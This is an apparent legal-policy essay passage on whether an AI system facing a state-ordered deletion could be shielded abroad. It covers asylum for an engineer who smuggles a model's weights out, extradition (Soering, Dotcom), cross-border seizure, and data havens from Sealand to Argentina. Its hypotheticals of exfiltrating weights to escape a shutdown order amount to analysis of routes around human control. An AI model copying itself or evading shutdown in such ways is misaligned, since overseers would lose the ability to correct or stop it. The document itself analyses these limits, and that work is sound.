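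The European Union has stricter rules for its own members. In April 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Malta had broken EU law by granting citizenship in return for fixed payments or investments (*Union citizenship*, 2025). An EU country therefore could not openly sell citizenship to an AI system whose owner promised to build a data centre. The European Commission had argued that Malta's investors lacked a genuine link with the country, but the court relied on solidarity and trust between member states. The legal scholar Martijn van den Brink criticises the ruling as thinly reasoned in *Why bother with legal reasoning?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He agrees, however, that *Nottebohm* was irrelevant, because it concerned the recognition of a nationality rather than how someone acquires it.

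An owner can avoid most of this by using a company. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice linked a company's nationality to the country where it was incorporated and had its registered office, and saw no analogy with *Nottebohm*. If a company from the host state owned the weights, the host could complain that destroying them damaged the company's property. The complaint might lead to compensation but would not restore a deleted copy.

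### An engineer who takes the weights abroad

The most realistic asylum claim would come from a human. Suppose an engineer at an American AI company learns that a court has ordered the deletion of a model. She believes the model deserves protection, so she copies its weights onto drives, flies to another country and asks for asylum.

She is plainly a person outside her own country. She also has good reason to fear prosecution, since stealing trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison under US federal law, but prosecution for theft would not normally count as persecution. Her views about AI could count as a political opinion, but she would have to show that the government was punishing her for them, for example with a much harsher sentence than an ordinary thief would receive. Her claim would be much stronger if the government had ordered the deletion to hide its own wrongdoing and the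 model contained the proof.

The host would then consider whether to exclude her for a serious non-political crime. Courts often ask whether the crime's main purpose was political and whether the act was proportionate to it. Copying a file to save an AI system looks more political than copying it to sell to a competitor, but a court might find the theft disproportionate if the model could help people build biological weapons. The Convention protects refugees from penalties for illegal entry, but not for theft. If her claim failed, the host could still let her stay, as Russia did with Snowden.

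Her asylum would not automatically cover the drives. Article 13 entitles refugees to at least the same property rights as other foreigners in similar circumstances. Article 30 requires the host, within its own laws, to let refugees who have been accepted for resettlement in another country take the assets they brought with them. Both would help someone who lawfully owned a copy, such as the company's founder or a person who had downloaded an open-weight model, but the engineer's copy is stolen. Her former employer could sue for it in the host's courts, and Article 2 requires refugees to obey local law, including any order to give up the drives.

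She might do better to submit the drives as evidence. If the weights helped to prove why she was in danger, the asylum authority could keep them until it had decided her case and any appeals were over, which can take years. Prosecutors in the host state might also hold them while investigating the theft. The system could not run from drives held in evidence, so the ordering state would in effect get the suspension it wanted, but not the deletion. It might not know where the drives were, because asylum authorities generally keep claims confidential from the applicant's own government.

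Once the state that ordered the shutdown found out, it could ask the host state to surrender the engineer or hand over the drives, and the host would treat these as separate requests. Even if the host rejected her asylum claim and sent her home, the drives could stay behind.

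## Extradition, legal assistance and court orders that reach abroad

Extradition is the procedure by which one state hands a person over to another state for trial or punishment. It would apply to an engineer who fled abroad with a model's weights, but not to the weights themselves. To get the weights, the state that ordered the shutdown would have to ask the host state for legal assistance, sue in its courts, or pressure a company that controls them.

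### How extradition works

The requesting state charges or convicts someone, then sends a formal extradition request, usually under a treaty. In urgent cases, the host state's police can often arrest the person before the full request arrives. In New Zealand, according to the Courts of New Zealand's *Dotcom v Minister of Justice & Anor* (2026), a court decides whether the person is eligible for surrender, and the Minister of Justice then decides whether to surrender them. Many countries divide the decision similarly. The person can usually challenge both decisions, so the process can take years.

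Extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries, a rule known as dual criminality. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires only that both states treat the underlying conduct as criminal, even if they name the offence differently. If the requesting state made it a crime to run a particular model and the host state had no such law, the host would normally have no duty to extradite someone just for running it. Stealing the model's weights would be more likely to meet the requirement, since most countries punish computer intrusion or the theft of trade secrets.

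An executive who lied about a deletion might be easier to extradite than one who openly refused to carry it out. Everalbum, for example, had to confirm its deletion under penalty of perjury, and perjury is a crime almost everywhere. Openly defying a civil order is usually contempt of court, which many extradition treaties do not cover.

States also commonly refuse to extradite people for political offences such as treason. The UN convention lets them refuse if they have substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. Some countries, including France and Russia, generally do not extradite their own citizens. Under the convention, a state that refuses only because the person is its citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors if the other state asks. A haven could therefore give citizenship to the people running an AI system, refuse to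 extradite them and prosecute them half-heartedly, although the convention requires it to treat the case like any comparable one.

Delay can also prevent extradition. TheLawyerMag's *Supreme Court finds man ineligible for surrender under Extradition Act* reports that in 2026 New Zealand's highest court ruled that too much time had passed to surrender a man whom Australia accused of a 2014 assault in Perth.

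### Soering and the death penalty

The best-known bar to extradition is the risk of grave ill-treatment. Jens Soering, a German, was in prison in England when the United States requested his extradition over murders in Virginia in 1985. Britain, which had abolished the death penalty for murder, asked the American authorities not to impose it, but Virginia's authorities replied that they would seek it, according to Inimõiguste giid's *Soering v. United Kingdom*. Britain did receive an undertaking that someone would make representations to the judge. The undertaking did not come from Virginia's governor, and a British court said it left "something to be desired", according to EachOther, a human rights website.

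Germany was among those that brought the case to the European Court of Human Rights (1989) that January. In July the court ruled that extradition would violate Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The European Database of Asylum Law's *Soering v. The United Kingdom* attributes the ruling to the possibility of a death sentence and the treatment Soering would face on death row. The court objected to the years of waiting in extreme conditions, especially for a man who had been eighteen and mentally disturbed at the time of the killings. It did not hold that the death penalty itself violated the Convention, which still allowed it in 1989.

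After the ruling, the United States and Virginia promised not to seek the death penalty, and Britain extradited Soering in January 1990. He received two life sentences and stayed in prison until 2019.

### Why nobody can extradite an AI system

An extradition request must concern a person accused or convicted of a crime. AI systems are property, which prosecutors cannot charge with an offence. Even companies, which many countries prosecute, cannot be extradited because they have no physical body to hand over, so prosecutors pursue their directors and assets instead.

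Extradition would be poorly suited to enforcing a shutdown order, even if the host state treated an AI system as a natural person. A state that orders a shutdown to prevent future harm is not accusing the system of a crime. That state might also regard the system as property, and could then hardly promise it a trial.

The people who operate the system can be extradited in the ordinary way. Extraditing them would do less to stop the system if someone else could run it.

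### Megaupload and Kim Dotcom

Megaupload was a file-sharing service run through a Hong Kong company, with rented servers in Virginia and the Netherlands, among other places. Its founder, Kim Dotcom, lived in New Zealand. American prosecutors alleged that he had designed the service to profit from pirated films and music, and that it had earned more than $175 million and cost copyright owners more than $500 million.

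In January 2012, New Zealand police arrested Dotcom in a raid on his Auckland mansion, according to The Independent. American authorities seized the company's internet addresses and took the site offline at once. Almost fifteen years later, Dotcom has not stood trial.

The New Zealand Court of Appeal's *Dotcom v Minister of Justice* (2026) recounts that the Supreme Court found Kim Dotcom eligible for surrender on 12 of 13 charges in 2020, rejecting one for conspiracy to launder money, and that the Minister of Justice ordered his surrender in August 2024. The New Zealand High Court (2025) dismissed his challenge in September 2025, and the Court of Appeal did the same on 1 July 2026. Dotcom has since applied for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to the Courts of New Zealand's *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police* (2026).

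Much of the recent argument was about Dotcom's likely sentence. An American expert advised the minister that it could be between 30 and 150 years, compared with the 12 to 15 years that the minister thought likely in New Zealand. The minister accepted that Dotcom, then aged 50, would probably die in prison if convicted, but decided that this would not "shock the conscience" of properly informed New Zealanders, which is the test for a disproportionately severe punishment. Courts in Canada and Europe use the same test in extradition cases. An AI company's executive who objected only that American sentences were harsh would probably also fail to block extradition.

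Dotcom also wanted New Zealand to prosecute him instead of extraditing him, as it had done with his colleagues Mathias Ortmann and Bram van der Kolk. They had pleaded guilty, helped the American investigators and received sentences of about two and a half years each. The New Zealand Court of Appeal rejected the comparison, mainly because the United States had dropped its extradition request for them but not for him. Since 2013, Britain has had a "forum bar", which can block extradition when much of the relevant activity took place in Britain. New Zealand has no such rule, so an engineer running a forbidden model from London might have a defence against extradition that an engineer in Auckland would not.

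The authorities could deal with Dotcom's property separately. New Zealand police had seized his devices in the raid, and the Supreme Court refused to let him challenge a decision to send the originals to the United States, according to TheLawyerMag's *Supreme Court approves transfer of seized devices for US extradition case*. But encryption and litigation had frustrated American efforts to examine devices belonging to Ortmann and van der Kolk until the two men cooperated. A state that obtained an AI system's encrypted weights would have the same difficulty, though it would matter less if the state only wanted to stop the system.

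American courts also ordered the forfeiture of assets in New Zealand and Hong Kong. They refused to hear the defendants' objections because the defendants were avoiding the criminal case, and an appeals court upheld this in 2016. An owner who stayed abroad to escape charges over an AI system could lose the chance to contest the forfeiture of its weights in an American court. But the United States would still need the host state's help to collect the weights.

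Much of Megaupload's data disappeared without any court ordering its deletion. In February 2013, the Dutch hosting company LeaseWeb began wiping more than 600 servers that had sat unused for a year, because nobody was paying for them and, it said, Megaupload had not replied to its warning. The business was easier to replace than the data, and Dotcom had launched a new file-storage service, Mega, from New Zealand the month before. An AI system with a second copy of its weights could start again in the same way.

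### Asking the host to seize the weights

In mutual legal assistance, one state asks another for help with a criminal case, such as searching a building, freezing a bank account or seizing a server. The state that receives the request uses its own officers and follows its own law, so the procedure complies with the *Lotus* rule against exercising power on another state's territory.

The main treaty on computer crime is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which about eighty countries, including the United States, had joined by 2025. According to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), the newer UN convention has 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States has not signed it.

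Both treaties deal with crime, so they don't cover most of the shutdown powers that exist today. The FTC's order against Everalbum was a civil settlement, and the European Commission's powers over models are regulatory. Neither authority could use the treaties just to enforce such an order abroad. That would change if someone had used the model to commit a crime, such as breaking into a hospital's network.

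The treaties would then support a seizure, but not necessarily a deletion. Both require states to empower their authorities to copy data and to make it inaccessible or remove it. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Budapest Convention suggests using this power against dangerous material, such as computer viruses or instructions for making bombs. A model that could write viruses would fit that description. But the report explains that removed data "is not destroyed, but continues to exist", so the suspect can have it back if the case ends in their favour. Authorities can also make data inaccessible by encrypting it, and either measure would amount to suspending an AI system.

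The UN convention uses almost the same words for this power, and a court might well interpret them in the same way. It also requires states, as far as their legal systems allow, to be able to confiscate equipment and other "instrumentalities" used in the crimes it covers. Confiscation is permanent, so it offers a better basis for deletion. If a court treated the weights as an instrument of crime, the host state could confiscate them and then either destroy or keep them. Innocent third parties would keep their rights, so a business that had bought its copy in good faith might be able to keep it. In 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) opened another treaty on confiscating criminal assets, which eight countries and the European Union have signed.

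A state could also ask the host state to have the model deleted, because the UN convention allows requests for any help that the host's law does not forbid. But the host may refuse if it believes that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or "other essential interests", or if the conduct is not a crime under its law. A government that used the model for military planning could easily cite its security as grounds for refusing.

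Governments are already discussing an additional protocol to the UN convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and that Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI more generally. They point out that the convention can already apply to crimes committed with AI, because its wording does not depend on the technology. The European Union and Britain want evidence of a gap before adding offences. New shared offences would make dual criminality easier to satisfy, but the proposals Anjum and Abdalla describe concern how people use AI, not whether a state must destroy a model on request.

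### Stolen weights and foreign judgments

If someone stole the weights, the owner could sue in the host state's courts without waiting for either government. Recovering a drive would not be enough, because the thief could have copied it, but under the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, a court can order the destruction of electronic files that contain an unlawfully acquired secret. A developer that wanted to comply with a deletion order could therefore have the files deleted abroad, and the court would not need to decide whether the model was dangerous. This would not work if the developer had sent the weights abroad itself to avoid the order.

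The ordering state would have more difficulty enforcing its own judgment abroad. Courts regularly enforce foreign judgments about private debts, but courts in common-law countries such as England have traditionally refused to enforce another state's criminal penalties, taxes and regulatory measures. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which makes civil judgments easier to enforce abroad, also excludes administrative matters. If the European Commission fined an AI company with no assets in Europe, it could struggle to collect the money, and it would probably find it just as hard to get a foreign court to enforce a recall.

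### Orders to companies with something to lose

A government can avoid asking for foreign help by ordering a company within its reach to act abroad. The reach of such an order depends mainly on what the company controls, wherever it keeps its files. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Budapest Convention, authorities can order a person on their territory to produce data stored elsewhere if that person can freely control it from there, but not if the person merely has the technical ability to reach someone else's files.

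In the Microsoft Ireland case, American courts disagreed about whether a warrant could reach emails stored abroad. In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a suspect in a drug investigation. Microsoft stored them in Dublin and argued that the warrant did not apply there. A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in July 2016, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires service providers subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data they control "within or outside of the United States". The government obtained a new warrant, and in April the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

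If an AI company rented storage in Dublin from an American cloud provider, American investigators might use the CLOUD Act to get a copy of the weights. The original would stay in Dublin, as the Act covers preserving and disclosing data and does not authorise anyone to delete it. To stop the system, a court would need another power over the company, like the one behind the Everalbum order. Still, the Act removes an American provider's simplest defence, that its servers are abroad.

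A company can also receive conflicting rulings, as Google did in *Google v. Equustek*. Equustek, a small Canadian technology company, accused a former distributor of selling copies of its products. The distributor left British Columbia and ignored court orders, so Equustek asked the courts to make Google remove the distributor's websites from search results. Google removed hundreds of pages, but only from its Canadian site. In June 2017, Canada's Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold an order requiring Google to remove the websites from its results worldwide, even though Google had not been a party to the original dispute.

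Google then went to a federal court in California, which ruled in November 2017 that Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States. The judge relied on an American law that protects internet companies from liability for other people's content. Google then asked the British Columbia court to change its order because of this ruling. The court refused in April 2018 because the American ruling did not require Google to show the results, so Google could comply with both by continuing to remove them.

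An AI company with offices in the ordering state would be in a similar position. If the host state only refused to enforce a deletion order, the company could still obey it, and the ordering state could punish the company if it didn't. If the host state made deletion illegal, the company could show the court a real conflict of laws. Canada's Supreme Court said Google could ask for a change to the order against it if obeying would break another country's law. A court might still refuse to help a company that had moved its weights to the host state to create the conflict.

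European judges were more cautious in *Google v. CNIL*. In 2015 CNIL, France's data protection authority, told Google that when it granted someone's request to remove search results about them, it had to remove the links from its sites worldwide. Google refused, and CNIL fined it €100,000 in March 2016. In September 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law required Google to remove the links only from its versions for EU countries and to discourage people in the EU from finding them elsewhere. The court added that EU law did not forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in March 2020.

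A court could apply the compromise in the CNIL case to an order to withdraw an AI system from a market, but not to an order to delete it, because a provider cannot destroy a file for French users and keep it for Brazilian ones. A court that wanted to respect other countries' choices would therefore have a reason to prefer withdrawal, unless the system could harm France from a server in Brazil.

### A promise to suspend the system

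The *Soering* case suggests how two states might settle a disagreement over deletion. In a hypothetical example, Country A wants to delete a model that its operator used to attack hospitals. The operator has moved the only surviving copy to Country B, whose law treats deleting an AI system as akin to killing it. A asks B to seize the servers and hand them over. B will help only if A promises to suspend the model and not delete it.

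*Soering* would give B's lawyers limited help, because the judgment concerned suffering on death row and a suspended system would experience nothing while it waited. Later cases fit better. In *United States v. Burns* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court required assurances against the death penalty in all but exceptional cases. In *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights treated execution itself as a reason not to hand someone over.

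If the UN convention were in force between the two countries, it would provide a basis for the bargain. Before refusing assistance on grounds such as its essential interests, B would have to discuss with A whether conditions could solve the problem. If A accepted help on those conditions, it would have to comply with them, but it would not need to agree that the system had any rights.

B would need to check that whoever made the promise had the power to keep it. In Soering's case, Britain's first assurance was weak because it was only that the judge would be told of Britain's wishes, which he could ignore. A letter from A's AI regulator would be no better if a court or the army could still order the deletion. The promise would also have to cover the system's stored state and rule out retraining.

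B might also ask how long the suspension would last. European courts can block extradition when someone faces a life sentence with no prospect of release, and they check whether the sentence can be reviewed. By analogy, B could insist on regular reviews of the suspension, since even Alexander and Simon accept that a permanent suspension would amount to deletion. But this requirement might be easy to meet. In Dotcom's case, the possibility of compassionate release or executive clemency satisfied New Zealand's minister.

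Checking that A kept its promise would be harder than visiting a prisoner. B could compare a digital fingerprint of the file with one taken before the handover, which would show that A still had the weights but not that it had stopped running them. B could keep a copy in case A broke its word, but A might fear that B would run it. Alternatively, A could hold an encrypted file and B the key, so that neither could restart the system alone, provided that neither had kept an unencrypted copy.

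Governments seeking a human suspect have a strong reason to give such assurances, because without them there may be no trial. Country A would face a similar choice if refusing meant the system kept running. It might still refuse if it thought even the stored weights were too dangerous. Country B could then suspend the system on its own territory, which would stop the attacks but leave B in control of the weights.

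## Data havens, from Sealand to Argentina's offer to AI companies

Extradition and legal assistance depend on a host state that is willing to cooperate, or at least to bargain, and a data haven is a place that refuses. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) uses law professor Michael Froomkin's definition of a data haven as "the information equivalent to a tax haven". A good one would have fast computers and very permissive laws on how people may use them.

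The term "data haven" was originally used as a warning. In the 1970s several countries restricted what personal information companies could keep in databases, and some companies moved their records to countries with looser laws. A German association of detective agencies, for example, decided to move its database to Luxembourg. By the 1990s the cypherpunks, a loose group of libertarian programmers, thought data havens were worth building, and in 2000 two of them tried to build one.

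### HavenCo on Sealand

Sealand is a Second World War anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality with himself as prince. In 1968 a British court acquitted him of firearms charges because the platform stood outside British territorial waters. Britain extended those waters to twelve miles in 1987, which put Sealand inside them. Neither Britain nor the United States recognised it as a state.

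Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, who founded HavenCo, had first considered the Caribbean island of Anguilla. But gambling and pornography were illegal there, and a court could close a company down. On Sealand, the Bates family could write whatever laws the business needed. HavenCo offered to store almost anything beyond the reach of other countries' courts, but refused spam, child pornography and laundered drug money. It planned to encrypt customers' data, post four armed guards and fill the server rooms with nitrogen so intruders would need breathing equipment. If attackers got in anyway, the staff would switch the machine off and perhaps destroy it. The founders predicted that annual revenue could reach $65 million by the end of its third year.

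HavenCo ended up with about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its supposed server rooms were not filled with nitrogen, and the company kept visitors out of them because they were almost empty.

HavenCo's internet connection failed without any government cutting it. The company that supplied its main connection went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. The replacement satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. Attackers could knock the network out for days by flooding it with traffic.

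Payments were a more basic problem. A gambling site needs banks, and to take payments in a country it typically had to set up a company there. It usually rented its servers there too, because HavenCo charged about ten times as much as a comparable data centre on land, by Lackey's estimate. "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks", he concluded. HavenCo couldn't protect customers who only wanted to hide their records either, because courts at home could still order them to produce the files.

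HavenCo also ran short of people. Hastings and his wife Jo quit within months of the launch, leaving Lackey to run a company that had never issued shares to its investors or staff.

HavenCo's business plan had listed breach of contract as the only risk from Sealand itself, and described it as unlikely because HavenCo would be occupying the platform. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed streaming films from Sealand without the studios' permission. The family could have made this legal under Sealand's law, but it refused because it feared that the United States would push Britain to put pressure on Sealand. Lackey later complained that HavenCo had faced more restrictions than an American internet provider.

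That November the family agreed to take over the company and pay its debts. According to Lackey, the family broke the agreement within days, kept his computers and left him unpaid. Roy's son Michael Bates disputes this and says he also put a lot of time and money into HavenCo and got almost nothing back. If Lackey is right, he had nowhere to take his complaint. A foreign court that held Sealand to its contracts would probably have had to reject its claim to be a sovereign state, which had been HavenCo's selling point. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

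The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu had earlier attributed HavenCo's failure to the power that governments hold over banks and other intermediaries. Grimmelmann considers this true but incomplete, and argues that HavenCo failed "not from too much law but from too little". The evidence supports both explanations. Banks kept the business small, but its hosts, the Bates family, took it over, and Sealand had no independent court or press to restrain them. An AI system on the platform would have had only the family's promise that nobody would wipe the disks.

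Few people needed what HavenCo sold. Most businesses could obey the law cheaply or find a large country that already allowed their business. The Tibetan government in exile, an early customer, had moved its website to a company in Arkansas by 2012. Criminals could rent servers with stolen credit cards, and people sharing pirated music used peer-to-peer networks, in which every user's computer holds some of the files. Similarly, someone who wants to keep an open-weight model after a government bans it doesn't need a haven, because they can keep a copy on a home computer. A haven matters more for a large system that has to run as a service in a place the authorities can find.

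### A bunker in Germany

CyberBunker offered a similar service from inside an ordinary country. Its Dutch founder, Herman Johan Xennt, started it in a former military bunker in the Netherlands. In 2013 he bought a much larger bunker, built for the West German armed forces, in Traben-Trarbach, Germany. The company advertised that it would host anything except child pornography and terrorism-related material. Its customers included Wall Street Market, then one of the largest drug markets on the dark web.

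Some of the people involved also claimed to have their own state. When Spanish police arrested Sven Olaf Kamphuis, a Dutch associate, over a large cyberattack in 2013, he reportedly told them he was a minister of the "Republic of CyberBunker" and had diplomatic immunity, but the claim didn't help him.

German police investigated the bunker for years and raided it in September 2019 with more than 600 officers. They arrested several managers at a nearby restaurant and seized hundreds of servers. In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted Xennt and seven others of forming or belonging to a criminal organisation, and sentenced Xennt to five years and nine months in prison. It acquitted them of aiding some 249,000 crimes that customers had committed through the servers, because prosecutors had not proved the defendants knew of the specific crimes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the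 convictions in 2023.

The acquittal, under German law, was the closest CyberBunker came to legal protection. European rules generally shield a hosting company from liability for customers' content that it doesn't know about. These rules protected the managers from some of the charges but didn't keep the servers running. The thick walls didn't help either, because the state that wanted the machines had the right to enter the building.

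An AI company that kept its only copy of a model in such a bunker would lose it in the same way. A foreign location would protect the model far better than the bunker's walls, because the state that issued the order would need the host country's cooperation.

### Software that nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which makes the deposit and the withdrawal hard to connect. The service runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain. Thousands of computers around the world each hold a copy of the blockchain and run its programs, so there was no single building to raid. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter or remove the main Tornado Cash contracts.

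In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash and barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The project's website went down, GitHub removed its code, and use of the mixer fell sharply. But its smart contracts continued to execute whenever someone sent them a transaction, and the developers could not have stopped them even under a court order.

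Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law allows the Treasury to block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or stop others from using them. It added that Congress could change the law to cover such software. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

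The contracts kept running after two of their developers were convicted. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, though he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two more serious charges.

An AI developer could not easily copy this arrangement. A smart contract is a small program that every participating computer can run, whereas a leading model needs many specialised chips working together. The reasoning in *Van Loon* wouldn't transfer well either, because a company's weights are plainly property, and so is any machine on which someone else runs a copy. Even if a developer published the weights and gave up all control over them, each running copy would still depend on a machine whose owner could switch it off.

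A hypothetical hybrid might use an unchangeable smart contract to hold cryptocurrency and pay a data centre every month for as long as it kept running a model. Neither a court nor an owner could stop the payments. But a court with jurisdiction over the data centre could still order it to stop running the model, so the contract would protect only the model's funding.

### Data embassies

Some governments have agreed not to interfere with another government's data stored on their territory. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and has a border with Russia, wanted copies of its most important public records abroad in case it lost control of its servers at home. In 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg, which provides space in a data centre. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part without Estonia's permission, and the equipment and data there are immune from search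 and seizure. People call this a data embassy, but it is not a diplomatic mission, and its protections come from the treaty.

Bahrain's version is a statute, issued by decree in 2018, that also covers private customers. Data that a foreign customer keeps in a Bahraini data centre is subject to the law of the customer's own country, and that country's courts can make orders about it. This is almost the opposite of a haven, because an American company's model weights would still be subject to American law in Bahrain, although the company might avoid this by making a subsidiary in a country with more favourable laws the customer.

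Saudi Arabia has drafted a more ambitious scheme, the Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for comment in April 2025. The draft has three kinds of hub:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would run its own data centre on Saudi soil under its own law.
- In an extended hub, a company would run the centre, and the foreign government's law would apply under an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
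- In a virtual hub, a provider would serve ordinary customers under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had designated, and Saudi courts would help to enforce that state's orders.

Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the draft, so for now it protects nobody.

Whether such immunity could cover a running AI model depends first on who owns the model. In the Luxembourg arrangement, the immunity belongs to Estonia, and a company could not claim it. If Estonia ran a model in its Luxembourg data centre and the United States wanted it deleted, Luxembourg could refuse to act because it had promised by treaty not to enter the data centre. The United States would then have to persuade Estonia, which could shut the model down at any time.

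The model's purpose would also matter. Estonia's treaty protects backup copies of state records, and a model that helped process pension claims might count as part of the same work. Protection would be harder to justify for a chatbot sold to customers in Brazil. Under the general law of state immunity, courts in many countries protect a foreign government's property from seizure when it serves a public purpose, but not when the government uses it for business.

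Unlike stored records, a running model can also harm people outside the building. If a model in a data embassy attacked a hospital, the government running it could be responsible for the attack under international law, and the host would have an urgent reason to end the arrangement. The host might not even need to enter the building, because it could cut the electricity and network cables from outside, unless the treaty obliged it to keep them connected. This kind of immunity therefore suits the stored weights of a suspended model much better than a running system.

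### Argentina's offer

President Javier Milei has made the most open bid so far to attract AI companies by promising not to regulate them. In June 2026 he wrote in the Financial Times that Argentina would give the industry the most attractive legal and tax framework in the world, according to ABC Color's *Milei ofrece desregulación y baja fiscalidad para el sector de la IA* (2026). In October he told the US Chamber of Commerce, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026) adds that visitor logs show frequent meetings between his government and technology figures, including the investor Peter Thiel and representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

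Argentina's appeal is partly physical, since Patagonia has cold air, strong winds, plentiful gas and few residents to object to noise. Green Capital, a Polish energy company, plans a $3 billion data centre there but had no customer for it by November. Argentina still lags behind neighbouring countries as a location for data centres.

Most of the legal offer is not yet law. The tax measure, known as the Super RIGI, would cut the corporate income tax rate from 25 to 15 percent for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries. The lower house gave it preliminary approval in June by 130 votes to 106, with seven abstentions (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei’s ‘Super RIGI’ investment bill approved by lower house*, 2026). In September the government accepted changes in the Senate, so the bill would have to go back to the lower house for final approval (Lucero Torres, *El oficialismo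 acepta cambios al Súper RIGI para obtener el dictamen*, 2026). It was still pending in November. Milei then put it on the agenda of a special session of Congress from 1 to 31 December, alongside the 2027 budget (Perfil, *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso*, 2026). The main sittings should fall between 14 and 18 December (Política Argentina, *La mesa política definió el cronograma de sesiones extraordinarias para diciembre*, 2026).

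A separate bill would replace Argentina's 1972 company law and create the "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots. Futurism quotes Milei as saying that "human shareholders may participate, but are not required". The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, presented the reform to a Senate committee in June, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026).

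The draft gives such a company less independence than Milei's description suggests. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous form needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Where money-laundering rules apply, it also needs a human compliance officer. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that companies without a clearly accountable human would leave a gap in liability. Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate by giving regulators a named structure to deal with. If he is right, it would also be easier for a foreign government trying to stop an AI system to identify whom to pursue.

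Neither bill, as these reports describe it, would stop Argentina from carrying out a foreign shutdown order. Milei's promise concerns Argentina's own rules. A country with no AI regulator can still extradite an engineer, search a data centre for a foreign prosecutor or let the owner of stolen weights sue in its courts. Argentina has had a modern extradition treaty with the United States since 2000 and joined the Budapest Convention on computer crime in 2018, and Milei has not offered to withdraw from either.

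He would also be unlikely to defy Washington. He is an ally of President Trump, and in October 2025 the US Treasury supported Argentina's currency with a $20 billion swap line. Lesta and Matera's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* notes that the December agenda includes a trade agreement with the United States as well as the Super RIGI. According to ABC News, the American data centre developer Crusoe has sought talks with Argentine officials about investments backed by the US government. Argentina might well ignore an order from Brussels that Washington also disliked, but it would be less likely to ignore an American order.

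The Super RIGI could create one real obstacle to a shutdown. It would guarantee investors about thirty years of legal stability, according to El Litoral's *El Senado busca el dictamen del super-Rigi* (2026). If a later government closed a data centre to please a foreign state, the owner might claim that this broke the guarantee and demand compensation. The argument would be weaker if the data centre had broken an existing Argentine law. The claim would also be for money, and Argentina could decide to pay rather than quarrel with a larger country.

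Argentina's thirty-year guarantee is only as reliable as the governments that have to keep it. The country elects a president again in 2027, and Milei has to offer such a guarantee because of its history of economic crises. Julian Assange lost his shelter in Ecuador's embassy after a change of president, even though Ecuador had made him a citizen.

### What lasting havens have had in common

Other kinds of haven have lasted for decades. In *Offshore* (2023), Brian Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst who teaches security studies at the University at Albany, expects AI companies to follow the path of offshore finance. He imagines a firm that wants to produce misinformation for a foreign election. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from Ireland, runs it in a Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey. He points out that shipowners already make similar arrangements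 for huge ships that anyone can track, so it should be easier with software.

The comparison with ships is a good one, and it shows that havens last when the states whose rules they undercut consent to them. A Panamanian flag is valuable because ports in Rotterdam and Los Angeles accept it. If they turned Panamanian ships away, owners would register somewhere else within weeks. Offshore companies similarly depend on banks and land registries in larger countries to recognize them, and some people in the states that accept these havens benefit from them. HavenCo never had that consent, but Estonia's data embassy has it fully because nobody objects to a government keeping a backup of its land register.

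The host also needs to earn enough from hosting to care about its reputation. Panama and Liberia earn a steady income from their ship registries, which they would lose if they began seizing ships at random. Sealand had one struggling tenant and little to lose by taking it over. On this count Argentina would be a far better host than Sealand, because seizing one company's data centre would scare off other investors the government was trying to attract.

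An AI system under a deletion order fits these conditions badly. Governments tolerate other countries' low taxes and cheap registration because the harm is gradual and they can recover some of the money by other means. They would be much less tolerant of a model they thought could attack hospitals or help someone make a biological weapon. The host might share their fear, since the system would be running on its territory. Protecting a single notorious system would probably also earn the host less than it could lose in ordinary AI business.

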